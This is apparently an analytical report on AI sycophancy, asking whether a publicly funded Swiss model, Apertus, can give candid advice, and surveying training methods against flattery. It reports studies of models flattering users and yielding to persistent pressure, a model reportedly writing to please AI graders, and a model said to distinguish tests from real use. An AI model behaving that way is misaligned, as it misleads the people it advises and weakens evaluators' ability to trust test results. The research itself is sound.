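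The team had also considered rating truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but kept only helpfulness to save time because the four ratings usually rose and fell together. The choice of rating did make a difference on a set of hard comparisons designed to test whether a judge values substance over style. An older judge, Qwen3-235B, picked the right answer 80.4 percent of the time when it rated truthfulness but only 67.9 percent when it rated helpfulness. These comparisons are relevant to flattery because a flattering answer often has an attractive style and poor substance. The newer judge, Qwen3.6-27B, got 80.9 percent right with helpfulness alone, about the same as the older judge with truthfulness. It might have done even better by rating truthfulness, but Xu and colleagues report only its helpfulness results.

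The 70B model was first trained on a fixed set of 245,898 pairs of answers. For each prompt, 24 models generated answers, Qwen3-235B scored them on all four qualities, and the team paired the best with the worst. Qwen3-235B was also one of the 24, and it generated 21.6 percent of the winning answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may have been biased towards its own answers. Alibaba's Qwen models together generated about 76 percent of the answers that the 70B model was trained to prefer.

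The Charter now has a short training stage of its own. A judge reads an answer alongside the Charter and writes a sentence or two of criticism, and the model learns to answer as it would have if it had seen that criticism. The stage took two hours and used 8,354 prompts from a safety dataset, so it probably included little ordinary advice about businesses or families. Only the 8B model went through it. The team left the stage out of the 70B model's training after that model got worse at mathematics, and later traced the problem to a configuration error.

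Fine-tuning is the clearest example of inheritance. The team noticed that some of the example answers it had collected still contained the name of EuroLLM, the European model, so it had models from OpenAI, MiniMax and Alibaba rewrite those answers with Apertus's identity. A habit of starting with praise is harder to search for than a wrong name, and could have passed unnoticed into Apertus from either the original answers or the models that rewrote them.

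The benchmarks the team lists for version 1.5 include tests of false beliefs, invented facts and unnecessary refusals, but none of flattery, so the results do not show whether the new judges made Apertus more candid. The team also changed the default system prompt. The one it recommended for version 1.0 summarised the Charter and told the model to revise its conclusions in response to stronger evidence. The default for version 1.5 only introduces the model and its abilities, so any guidance on candour has to come from training or from the organisation that runs the service.

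### Feedback from Lumo users

The next version of Apertus may use direct human feedback. In September 2026 the team announced an agreement with Proton under which people who use Apertus 1.5 in Lumo can choose to send anonymised feedback on its answers. Anchisi reports that this is the researchers' first access to voluntary feedback from real-world use, which Schlag called "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". Anchisi also reports that Lumo reaches tens of millions of people.

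The effect on flattery depends on how the researchers use the feedback. They could use it to find faults to investigate, such as an invented law or clumsy Romansh, with little risk of making Apertus more flattering. They could also turn it into preference data. Lumo's users would then judge answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena voters did, and those voters tended to favour answers that agreed with them on moral questions. The agreement does not commit the team to either use.

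If the team did train on this feedback, Apertus could become more flattering without any change in the universities' income. The team could test this by training two copies of the next version, one with Lumo's feedback and one without, and giving both the same requests for advice. Comparing how much the two copies flatter would measure the effect of training on user approval when the developer has no customers, which nobody has yet measured.

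### Whether Apertus offers an independent second opinion

Someone who suspects that ChatGPT is flattering her might ask Apertus the same question. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less the second answer helps her.

Suppose each of two advisers wrongly endorses 30 percent of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, both endorse the same bad plan 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percent, of the time. If the second adviser instead endorses 60 percent of the bad plans that the first endorses, that figure rises to 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 percent, although each adviser's own error rate is still 30 percent.

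| Outcome for 100 bad plans | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers object | 49 | 58 |
| One objects and the other endorses the plan | 42 | 24 |
| Both endorse the plan | 9 | 18 |

The second adviser catches 21 of the 30 bad plans that get past the first if the two advisers' mistakes are independent, but only 12 if their mistakes overlap. Overlap also makes the advisers look more trustworthy, because they disagree about 24 bad plans instead of 42.

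The user sees only the endorsements, so she also needs to know how much they should raise her confidence in a plan. Suppose half of all plans are good and both advisers endorse every good one. After one endorsement, the chance that a plan is bad is about 23 percent. A second endorsement reduces it to 8 percent if the advisers' mistakes are independent, but only to 15 percent if they overlap.

There is good evidence that language models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. (The 60 percent in the example is instead how often the second adviser fails at all.) Models that shared a developer or an architecture tended to make more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly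 correlated errors even when they shared neither.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the Qwen judges did this, their scores would have pulled Apertus towards Qwen's habits, including the bad ones. Apertus may therefore be a poorer check on a Qwen model than on ChatGPT, although OpenAI's open-weight model also wrote some of the examples for version 1.5.

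Neither study tested advice, so we don't know how much Apertus's and ChatGPT's mistakes would overlap on something like a business plan. The overlap could be fairly small, since Apertus is less capable than the leading models and probably makes more mistakes of its own. A weaker adviser can still give a better second opinion. If the second adviser endorsed 45 percent of bad plans, but independently of the first, both would endorse 13.5 percent, compared with 18 percent if the second were as accurate as the first but their mistakes overlapped.

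Apertus is most clearly independent of ChatGPT when mistakes come from OpenAI's own decisions. The universities have no advertisers, and OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 would not have changed a copy of Apertus. Apertus offers less protection against habits that both models learned from ordinary text, similar preference data or related models.

The caterer can create some of the overlap herself by telling both assistants how excited she is, which cues both to encourage her. She would probably learn more by leaving her hopes out of the second request. She would also need to check which model each assistant uses, because Alpha Chat runs a version of Apertus closely related to the one in Lumo.

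Researchers could measure the overlap by giving ChatGPT and Apertus several hundred plans with known flaws and counting how often Apertus endorsed the ones ChatGPT had endorsed. They would also need to include sound plans, because an adviser that objected to every plan would catch all of ChatGPT's mistakes but be useless.

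## Pressures on a publicly funded adviser: popularity, politics and low use

The Swiss universities behind Apertus have no subscribers, but they still have to persuade someone to fund the next version. There are three reasons to doubt premise 3 of the incentive argument, which holds that a publicly funded developer faces no pressure similar to a company's need for returning customers. A public service that defends its budget with usage figures may want to please its users. A government or donor may want answers that favour its own positions. And people may ignore an adviser that they find less capable or less agreeable than ChatGPT, which would tempt its developer to copy whatever makes ChatGPT popular.

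Public AI advisers are too new to show how strong these pressures become. Public broadcasting is the closest precedent, and supporters of public AI often cite it. The Public AI Network praises the BBC for having a charter that commits it to a public mission. Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* put Mozilla's plan under the heading "The PBS of AI", after the US network of non-commercial television stations.

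### Why a public service may want to please

Apertus uses a lot of shared public equipment. The Swiss AI Initiative reports that the national supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million hours of graphics-processor time to the project. The ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, also provides funding. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the model's user community, acknowledged to Ibrahim that there is some debate over how Switzerland allocates this computing power. Four million downloads are a more persuasive argument in that debate than a record of correctly telling people that their plans are bad.

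The effect on the answers would depend on which figures the funders ask for. Downloads mostly reflect developers' interest, and a canton that wants to translate documents has no use for flattery. An advice service would more naturally report how many people came back and how satisfied they were. Flattery could raise both figures, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving answers more highly and said they were more likely to use the chatbot again. The Apertus team will see more user reactions now that Proton passes on voluntary feedback from Lumo, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported.

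Complaints could push in the same direction. A shopkeeper may write to his member of parliament if the adviser tells him he has no case against his landlord. If it wrongly encourages him to sue, he will probably blame the court rather than the adviser when he loses. Ministers would therefore hear more about unwelcome answers than flattering ones.

This pressure is still weaker than the pressure on a company. A company that loses a tenth of its subscribers soon loses about a tenth of its subscription income, while a university's grant may stay the same for years. Public bodies also do unpopular work, such as collecting taxes, without needing good ratings. Premise 3 is probably false if we take it literally, but a public developer may well be freer to be candid than a company.

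### What viewers of public and commercial news learn

Broadcasters also have to choose between what audiences enjoy and what audiences need to know. Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, studied whether viewers of public news know more than viewers of commercial news. In 2010 they asked people in six countries between 10 and 16 questions about current events. People who already follow politics may prefer public channels, so viewers of those channels might know more even if the news taught them nothing. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched people who watched a channel's news at least five days a week with people who watched it less but were similar in age, education, interest in news and use of other media.

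Public news had a clear advantage in the United Kingdom and Norway. A summary on Good Authority, a political science website, describes the advantage in Japan and Canada as small but significant. South Korea showed no difference, and Italians who watched commercial news did better than those who watched the public broadcaster.

Britain's Channel 4 is publicly owned but earns most of its money from advertising. Watching its news was associated with more knowledge than watching ITV, the main commercial channel, but less than watching the BBC. This suggests that public ownership is not all that matters. Three channels in one country are weak evidence, but the result is a reason for public AI projects to be cautious about selling advertising.

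*Public Media Autonomy and Accountability* (Benson, Powers and Neff, 2017) collects funding and audience figures for 12 democracies, four of which were also in the survey. The figures come from slightly different years, and the British funding figure includes Channel 4 and a Welsh-language channel.

| Country | Public funding per person per year | Funding set for several years | Public TV's audience share | Advantage of public news in viewers' knowledge |
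|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $177 | No | 41% | Large |
| United Kingdom | $100 | Yes | 31% | Large |
| Japan | $43 | No | 27% | Small |
| Canada | $31 | No | 5.5% | Small |

Money is only part of the explanation. Soroka and colleagues found that viewers' knowledge was modestly related to the share of a broadcaster's income that came from public funds, and it looked more strongly related to the broadcaster's legal independence from government. Of the six public broadcasters, Italy's had the least legal protection, and Britain's and Norway's had the most. But Britain's and Norway's were also generously funded, so a comparison of six countries cannot separate the effects of funding and independence. The researchers also say they cannot confirm these patterns statistically.

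O'Mahen's (2015) study of 14 countries, *A Big Bird effect?*, comes closer to testing the incentive argument. He reasoned that a well-subsidised broadcaster worries less about competing with entertainment channels for advertising, so it can cover public affairs more thoroughly. He found that watching public television raised people's knowledge and narrowed the gap between more and less educated viewers, but only in countries with significant subsidies. If his explanation is right, an organisation can provide a better service when it doesn't have to chase an audience, as supporters of public AI hope.

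Surveys like these take one measurement, so some of the advantage may still reflect who chooses to watch. Strömbäck (2016), in *Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment Matter?*, surveyed the same 2,281 Swedes four times in 2014. In each of the last three rounds, he asked about six events that had been in the news since the previous round, so nobody could have known the answers at that earlier point. He also controlled for people's general political knowledge at the start.

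Daily viewers of *Rapport*, a public news programme, correctly answered about half a question more than similar people who never watched it. Daily viewers of news on TV4, a commercial channel, did slightly worse than those who never watched it, by at most a quarter of a question. *Aktuellt*, another programme from the same public broadcaster as *Rapport*, had a clear effect in only one of the three rounds. Both public programmes had the same owner and source of income, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as their format or content. Two AI models with identical public funding could differ in candour for similar reasons.

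Soroka and colleagues cite an exception, a Norwegian study that followed voters over time and found no advantage for the public broadcaster. But the most recent large comparison, *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in Eighteen Countries across the Global North* (2026), again links traditional news, especially from public broadcasters, with greater political knowledge.

### Where the comparison with broadcasting fails

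A news bulletin is the same for everyone who watches it, so its editors can choose stories that please most viewers but can't flatter each viewer individually. It is also public, so rival journalists and politicians can object to it. When an assistant flatters the would-be caterer who loses €1 on every lunch, only she sees the answer, and she has little reason to object because it pleases her.

The studies of broadcasting also measured factual knowledge. Learning who won an election rarely hurts anyone's pride the way learning that you treated your sister badly does. The results support the idea that public funding can improve the factual information people receive, but they give little reason to expect more honest answers about people's own conduct.

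A television broadcaster can reach people who are not looking for information by putting the news between two popular programmes. Soroka and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why people with little interest in politics are better informed in countries with strong public broadcasters. An AI adviser, however, reaches only people who ask it a question, and those who most need correction may prefer to ask an assistant that agrees with them.

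An AI adviser is easier to check than a broadcaster in one respect. Researchers can send a model the same request a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which they could not do with a newsroom.

### When the government or a donor wants to look good

Suppose the caterer's town refuses her a food licence, and she asks a public adviser whether to appeal. She has a strong case, but the adviser tells her the town's decision was sound. This answer favours the town at her expense, so it is political bias, not sycophancy. A test for sycophancy would probably miss it, because the model disagreed with the user. A better test would describe the same refusal twice, once by a town in her own country and once by a town abroad, and compare the advice.

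A public adviser would face this conflict of interest often, since people would ask it about taxes, benefits and permits. Companies can have similar conflicts because they want government contracts and fear regulators. Since 2023, China has also required chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", whoever owns them. But a government that owns a model can change it without passing a law or persuading a company.

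Publicly funded broadcasters have sometimes resisted their governments. Benson and colleagues note that the BBC and Denmark's public broadcaster, DR, were far ahead of most commercial media in challenging their governments' policies during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters*, Hanretty (2010) compared 36 broadcasters to find out what makes them independent of politicians in practice. Legal protection explained much of their independence once he accounted for the size of each country's news market. Party polarisation made no significant difference. In his earlier thesis, *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (2009), he argued that a large news market makes news more standardised and professional, which gives politicians less reason to interfere, and that legal protection makes interference less likely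 to succeed. Legal protection may matter even more for AI, because AI developers have had less time than journalists to develop professional standards and a small country may have only one public model.

Private donors can exert pressure too. According to Benson and colleagues, PBS created a series on the US economy in 2012 that closely followed the business interests of its sponsor, Dow Chemical. A year later it made a documentary about drones with money from Lockheed Martin, a drone manufacturer. Its 2014 series on the problems caused by public pensions was funded by the foundation of a billionaire who was campaigning to abolish such pensions. A producer of the investigative series *Frontline* said that companies and large donors had been even less willing than the government to support critical work. Current AI, whose funders include Google and Salesforce, could face similar difficulties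 if people asked its chatbot about those companies.

A strong argument against state-run AI is that if a population relied on one public adviser, any future government could use it to influence people in private conversations. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, observes that the capture of a country's public media tends to come before wider restrictions on freedom.

Defenders can reply that a few companies already hold this kind of influence and that voters cannot remove their directors. They can also point out that Apertus is published, so if a government pressed the universities to change it, people could keep running the earlier version. A broadcaster's audience and ChatGPT's users do not have that option. Keeping the earlier version protects people who notice the change and have suitable hardware, but probably not those who use whatever version the official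 website offers.

### Apertus after its first year

Political control of an adviser matters less if hardly anyone consults it. The four million downloads of Apertus from Hugging Face do not show how many people use the model, since one developer may download it repeatedly and another may offer it to thousands of users, so they are not comparable with ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside organisations or projects that had used Apertus, and of more than 100 modified versions. He accepts that it is still unclear how much of the model's potential has turned into actual use.

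Most of the uses Ibrahim describes are not personal advice. In Ticino, the migration office benefits most from the canton's translation service. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, and EPFL used it in a set of tools for building medical AI. These are good uses for an open model, but they show little about whether people would ask it about their debts or quarrels.

Some early users called Apertus "unusable". SwissCommunity, a publication for Swiss people abroad, reported criticism of its mistakes as well as experts' view that it needed time. The computer scientist Christian Winkler tried the larger version soon after its release and reported the results in *Apertus tested*. It gave the wrong founding date for a German publisher and counted two e's in "strawberry", but explained a search algorithm very well in French. It translated a passage into Romansh but failed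 to understand a question in that language.

Opinions differ on how far Apertus is behind other models. The project says on its website that Apertus is competitive with the top open models of its size. Ibrahim reports that the original 70B model scored well behind similar open-weight models on the team's own benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for clients, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models at release. It considers version 1.5 much better, though still behind other open-weight models at tasks that require several independent steps.

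Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a public adviser. Apertus 1.5 gave more useful answers than its predecessor and was more likely to refuse when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not yet used Apertus in client work.

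Weakness of this kind can make candour less valuable, because users have good reason to doubt corrections from an adviser that often gets facts wrong. The caterer might dismiss a correct warning about her prices because the same model misinformed her about her licence the day before.

### A candid adviser with few users

A public developer could have an honest reason to make its adviser more agreeable, since the adviser can only help people who consult it. In an invented example, 1,000 people have plans that will lose money. Without a public adviser, they would all ask a commercial assistant that corrects half of such plans. The developer can offer a very candid adviser that attracts 100 of these people or a more agreeable one that attracts 300.

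| | Very candid adviser | More agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People who use it | 100 | 300 |
| Share of bad plans it corrects | 90% | 60% |
| Bad plans it corrects | 90 | 180 |
| Corrections those people would have received anyway | 50 | 150 |
| Additional corrections | 40 | 30 |

The more agreeable adviser has three times as many users and corrects twice as many plans, so it would look better in an annual report. But the candid adviser does more good, because a company's assistant would have made 150 of the agreeable one's 180 corrections anyway. The agreeable adviser would need more than 400 users to do better. If people would otherwise have received no advice, however, the agreeable adviser would do more good, with 180 corrections to the candid one's 90. A public service for people who can't afford other advice might therefore reasonably accept a little less candour in return for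 more users.

The developer may be able to increase use without making its model more flattering. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to return to a newer model than to a more flattering one. If that holds for public advice, a developer worried about low use should first try to improve its model's abilities. This is expensive, though, and for a team that cannot match the leading companies' computing budgets, a more agreeable tone may be the cheapest way to increase use.

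### Safeguards from public broadcasting

Benson and colleagues recommend four protections for public media that could all apply to AI. One is multi-year funding, which makes it harder for a government to punish particular programmes. The funding periods in their study ranged from two years in Germany to six in Britain. The Apertus team has released a new version about once a year and plans version 2.0 for 2027. A six-year budget would cover several versions, so one candid but unpopular version would not immediately put the team's funding at risk.

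Critics who expect public projects to be inefficient have a fair objection that a long funding guarantee would also protect a poor service. Such a guarantee doesn't seem essential either, since Norway's broadcaster was among the best regarded even though its funding was set each year. Benson and colleagues chose broadcasters that researchers already admired and looked for policies those broadcasters shared, so their study cannot show which policies made them successful.

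They also recommend a legal charter and an oversight body at arm's length from the government. The charter limits political interference and commits the broadcaster to diverse, high-quality programmes. Several authorities appoint the overseers, whose terms end at different times, so a new government cannot replace them all at once. A charter for an AI adviser could require the model to correct users when the facts call for it and forbid funders from judging the model by satisfaction scores.

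This independence may conflict with other aims of public AI. The Public AI Network wants the public to have ultimate control and developers to change course in response to feedback, although it also wants long-term independence. Schneier and colleagues call for political oversight and public participation. It might be sensible for parliament to decide the adviser's purpose, budget and languages, and for the independent body to handle complaints about its answers. Ministers could then demand that the adviser be franker in general, but could not ask for more favourable answers about their own policies, such as a pension reform.

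The fourth protection is audience councils and surveys, which keep a broadcaster in touch with the public. A council for an AI adviser could read anonymised conversations and judge whether the advice was good. Its members would have less reason than the user to prefer a flattering answer, because the advice was for someone else.

Legal protections depend on governments respecting them. In *Funding Democracy*, a study of 33 countries, Neff and Pickard (2021) found that countries with secure funding and strong protections for public media tend to have healthier democracies. This may be partly because healthy democracies are more willing to leave their broadcasters alone. In July 2025, after President Trump accused PBS and National Public Radio of bias, the US Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years of public broadcasting.

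Published training records add a protection that broadcasters cannot easily offer. If a ministry had a clause calling for respect towards its energy policy added to the Swiss AI Charter, anyone could find it by comparing the old and new versions. The records would be less useful against pressure that left no trace, such as a quiet request to drop a test that embarrassed the government. They also do not cover changes a company makes when it offers the model in its own service, so outsiders would still need to test the finished service, for example by asking it about the refused food licence at home and abroad.

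## Training a public model on something other than approval

A public developer that wants a frank adviser can replace approval as the training signal or try to correct it. It could collect people's judgments after they have seen how the advice turned out, have experts grade the answers, or check them against an answer key. It could also give an AI judge written principles against flattery, or train the model on examples designed to reduce it. Companies can use all of these methods too, so public ownership matters only if it makes these methods easier to use or check.

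Three replies to the would-be caterer help show what each method rewards: the encouraging one, the candid one that explains the €1 loss on every lunch, and a harsh one. The harsh reply tells her that she isn't cut out for business and should keep her job, without mentioning her prices. A method that rewarded it would only replace flattery with needless discouragement.

### Judging advice by its results

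Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore distinguish two values of an answer, which in simplified form are

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

*U* measures how well things go for the user from situation *s*. The immediate value averages *U* over *b*, the user's beliefs about the situation after reading the answer. The hindsight value averages *U* over *P*, an estimate of the real situation that does not depend on what the assistant told her. False hope can raise the immediate value, but an answer can change the hindsight value only by changing what the user does next.

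Suppose the caterer values a successful business at +10, a failed one at −10 and her present job at 0. The encouraging reply convinces her that the plan has a 70 percent chance of success, so she values the plan at +4. If the real chance is 5 percent, the plan is worth −9. The candid reply leads her to keep her job, so it scores 0. She would therefore rate the encouraging reply 4 points higher immediately, but the candid one 9 points higher in hindsight. The harsh reply also scores 0 if she keeps her job, so in hindsight she would rate the candid reply above it only if she had used the candid reply's explanation to fix her prices.

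Real results can take months, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played a customer who asked a shopping assistant about products, decided what to buy, learned whether the purchase met her needs, and only then rated the assistant. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on these ratings and another on ratings given before the customer knew the result. They tested both with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

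| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, up to 1 for a suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally happy with both assistants, although one often misled them. This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to good advice. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because a language model supplied the training ratings for both copies. It also provides little evidence about flattery in general. Learning to be honest about televisions reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the hindsight copy scored 66.7 percent,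 compared with 68.5 percent for the original model and 70.0 percent for the copy trained on immediate ratings.

The method's main weakness is the simulation. A simulator can easily check whether a television has the right resolution, and it could calculate the caterer's losses from her own figures. But if it tended to predict that determined founders succeed, it would reward the encouraging reply. A quarrel between sisters involves a long chain of cause and effect, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for such chains.

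A developer could instead ask real users. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, then asks again when it detects a related email, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust rating changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

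That is a small sample, and about 69 percent of the conversations the extension captured concerned homework. Of the five ratings, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only barely. The study is more useful as a guide to what collecting such ratings requires. Participants received between $40 and $100 each, or roughly $4.50 to $11 for every pair of ratings, while a thumbs-up costs nothing. The extension also had to track their browsing and email. It kept the browsing history on their computers unless they agreed to share it, but three of the eight still wanted finer control.

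This expense can lead a developer back to training on retention. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes work on Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot. Measuring users' symptoms would have required surveys, which are burdensome and which many users stop answering. Return visits are logged automatically, so the developers used those as the outcome, alongside other signals meant to protect users' welfare. A public service with a small survey budget might make the same choice. For some questions it may have a better measure, because governments already hold business registrations and tax returns that show whether a firm survived. Linking those records to private conversations would require people's consent, and many would reasonably refuse.

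### Experts and answer keys

Grading replies against an answer key avoids the wait if the question has a definite answer. At 400 lunches a day, the correct answer to the caterer's question is a loss of €400. The candid reply passes, while the encouraging one fails, as does the harsh one, which contains no figures. But a reply that stated the loss correctly and then told her to trust her instincts would also pass.

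Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded models separately for factual correctness, resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position and not agreeing too readily. This reduced flattery on all of their measures across five base models. On a separate benchmark, it reduced the influence of answers suggested by the user by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure. Removing the rewards one at a time showed that each controlled a different part of the behaviour. A developer that rewarded only correct answers should therefore expect to fix only part of the problem. In OLMo 3's last training stage, the rewards were checkable, but the model's agreement with users' opinions still rose.

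Most requests for advice have no answer key, so an expert has to judge the replies. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) offers a good model. Expert raters scored replies to advice seekers against six statements, imagined the person following the advice consistently for a few months, and named one thing they would add or change. An accountant asked for one change to the encouraging reply would surely start with the price. She would probably want the harsh reply to give a reason, so the candid reply should score highest.

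Expertise is expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively so. If an accountant costs €60 an hour and spends five minutes on each comparison, 10,000 comparisons, the number Liang and colleagues used to train on each of their tasks, cost €50,000. Covering all 380,537 ordinary prompts used for Apertus 1.0 would cost about €1.9 million, but most of those didn't need an accountant. Disagreement between experts is a bigger problem than cost. Two accountants will agree about a €1 loss, but two family counsellors may disagree about who should apologise, and their grades would then teach the model one profession's or one person's view.

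### Principles that name flattery

An AI judge costs far less than an accountant, and its instructions can mention flattery directly, which those used for Apertus did not. The judge could be told to give no credit for agreeing with the user, but experiments on models that write answers, rather than judge them, suggest that this instruction may not be enough.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the user leaned one way or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately but sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

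A judge could apply the same idea by comparing two replies to the caterer's figures, one written after she said she was excited and one after she said she expected to fail. Both should report the €1 loss. The encouraging reply would lose marks because the model would probably have given a pessimistic caterer a different verdict. The harsh reply might pass if the model was equally harsh in both cases, so the principles would also need to require replies to give a reason based on the user's own facts. Anderson and colleagues suggest similar standards, including brief explanations for disagreement and a clear separation between emotional support and endorsement. They add that researchers would need to check whether such standards predict results that matter to people.

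Good principles don't help a judge that lacks the facts. The simulated customers in the shopping experiment were also AI judges, and they rewarded false claims because they could not see the products' features. A judge that never multiplies out the caterer's costs could likewise mistake a confident tone for candour. Models can also learn to write for the judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's impression, but it is a familiar risk of strong optimisation.

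### Examples and penalties aimed at flattery

A developer can also train the model on examples of resisting flattery. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) summarises an early version of this method by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on generated questions in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer. The models then flattered significantly less on new prompts.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that would especially suit a public developer. The model first answers a plain question. Researchers then add a sentence in which the user says she prefers a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer. Because the examples come from the model itself, they don't bring in another company's habits or become outdated, as examples from an older, weaker model would. If Apertus found the €1 loss in a plain list of the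 caterer's figures, this method would train it to report the same loss after reading about her childhood dream, but it would not help if Apertus missed the loss in the plain list.

Developers can combine examples with penalties, such as the penalty Mohsin and colleagues used for agreeing too readily or the reward correction Shapira and colleagues propose. All of these methods risk making a model stubborn.

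In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba for stubbornness. They trained each model to keep a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" They measured how often the model corrected a wrong answer after receiving real evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's claim. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

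| Type of question | Drops a correct answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it after the user makes the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Numerical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The training made the model firmer on every type of question. On lesser-known facts it also became more open to evidence, so firmness and openness can be compatible. But on numerical problems it became much less likely to accept a correct worked solution from the user. If the caterer came back with a supplier's quote that cut her costs from €9 to €6 a lunch, she would make €2 on each, but a model that had learned only to stand firm might keep telling her that she was losing money.

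Training on both skills together worked better, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question type it failed to improve both. Alibaba's Qwen3 rarely gave way before training, and training it only to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four question types. Developers should therefore test how often a model gives way before training it to resist pressure.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of change, which may explain the difficulty. More hopefully, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving way and self-correction look like a single tendency when a model has to cut its reply short, but separate when it has room to finish reasoning. Self-correction then becomes the larger effect. One fairly simple step for developers is therefore to let the model work through the caterer's new quote before it gives a verdict.

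### What companies report about their own models

Companies are already reducing flattery, although they rarely disclose exactly how. Anthropic reported that each of its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on its tests for flattery and for encouraging delusions. It also released its testing tool so that others could compare models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a more recent model though not its newest, describes it as "markedly improved" on flattery since Sonnet 4.6. The card also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The harsh reply to the caterer would be one of these. According to the card, the model can largely tell tests from real use, which is a reason for caution about any test score, but Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behaviour.

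OpenAI's reporting is harder to use for this purpose. The safety and alignment chapters of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for health advice, hallucinations and deception, but none for flattery. OpenAI may measure flattery under another name, but without a separate result, outsiders can't easily track it from one model to the next.

Tang and colleagues staged 25-turn arguments that provide the best independent check. The table shows the share of conversations in which each commercial model ended up asserting the false assumption or the stereotype.

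| Model | False assumptions, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, so its own results may be too favourable. The false-assumption figures include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which a model didn't know the correct position at the start. Even so, a model that its developer calls markedly improved still conceded a lot to a persistent user. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving way, and models weakened their position in 44.3 percent of the turns that contained one. The caterer could therefore do more to change the verdict by describing her dream of owning a business than by making any argument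 about her prices.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro is further evidence that a commercial developer can do much better than some of its rivals without becoming a public body.

### The freedom to accept lower ratings

A public developer's freedom to ignore ratings matters most where candour is unpopular. Candour was hardly unpopular in the shopping experiment, where people rated the more honest assistant only 0.05 points lower at first and over a point higher once they knew the result. A shop could adopt hindsight training for commercial reasons, since it would have fewer returns to process.

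The freedom to train a public model on something other than approval matters more when people ask about their own conduct. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies about a quarrel more highly than disapproving ones. They get no later evidence to change their minds, as a buyer does when a recommended television turns out to be faulty. A company that trained its model to be candid on such questions might therefore have to accept lower ratings indefinitely.

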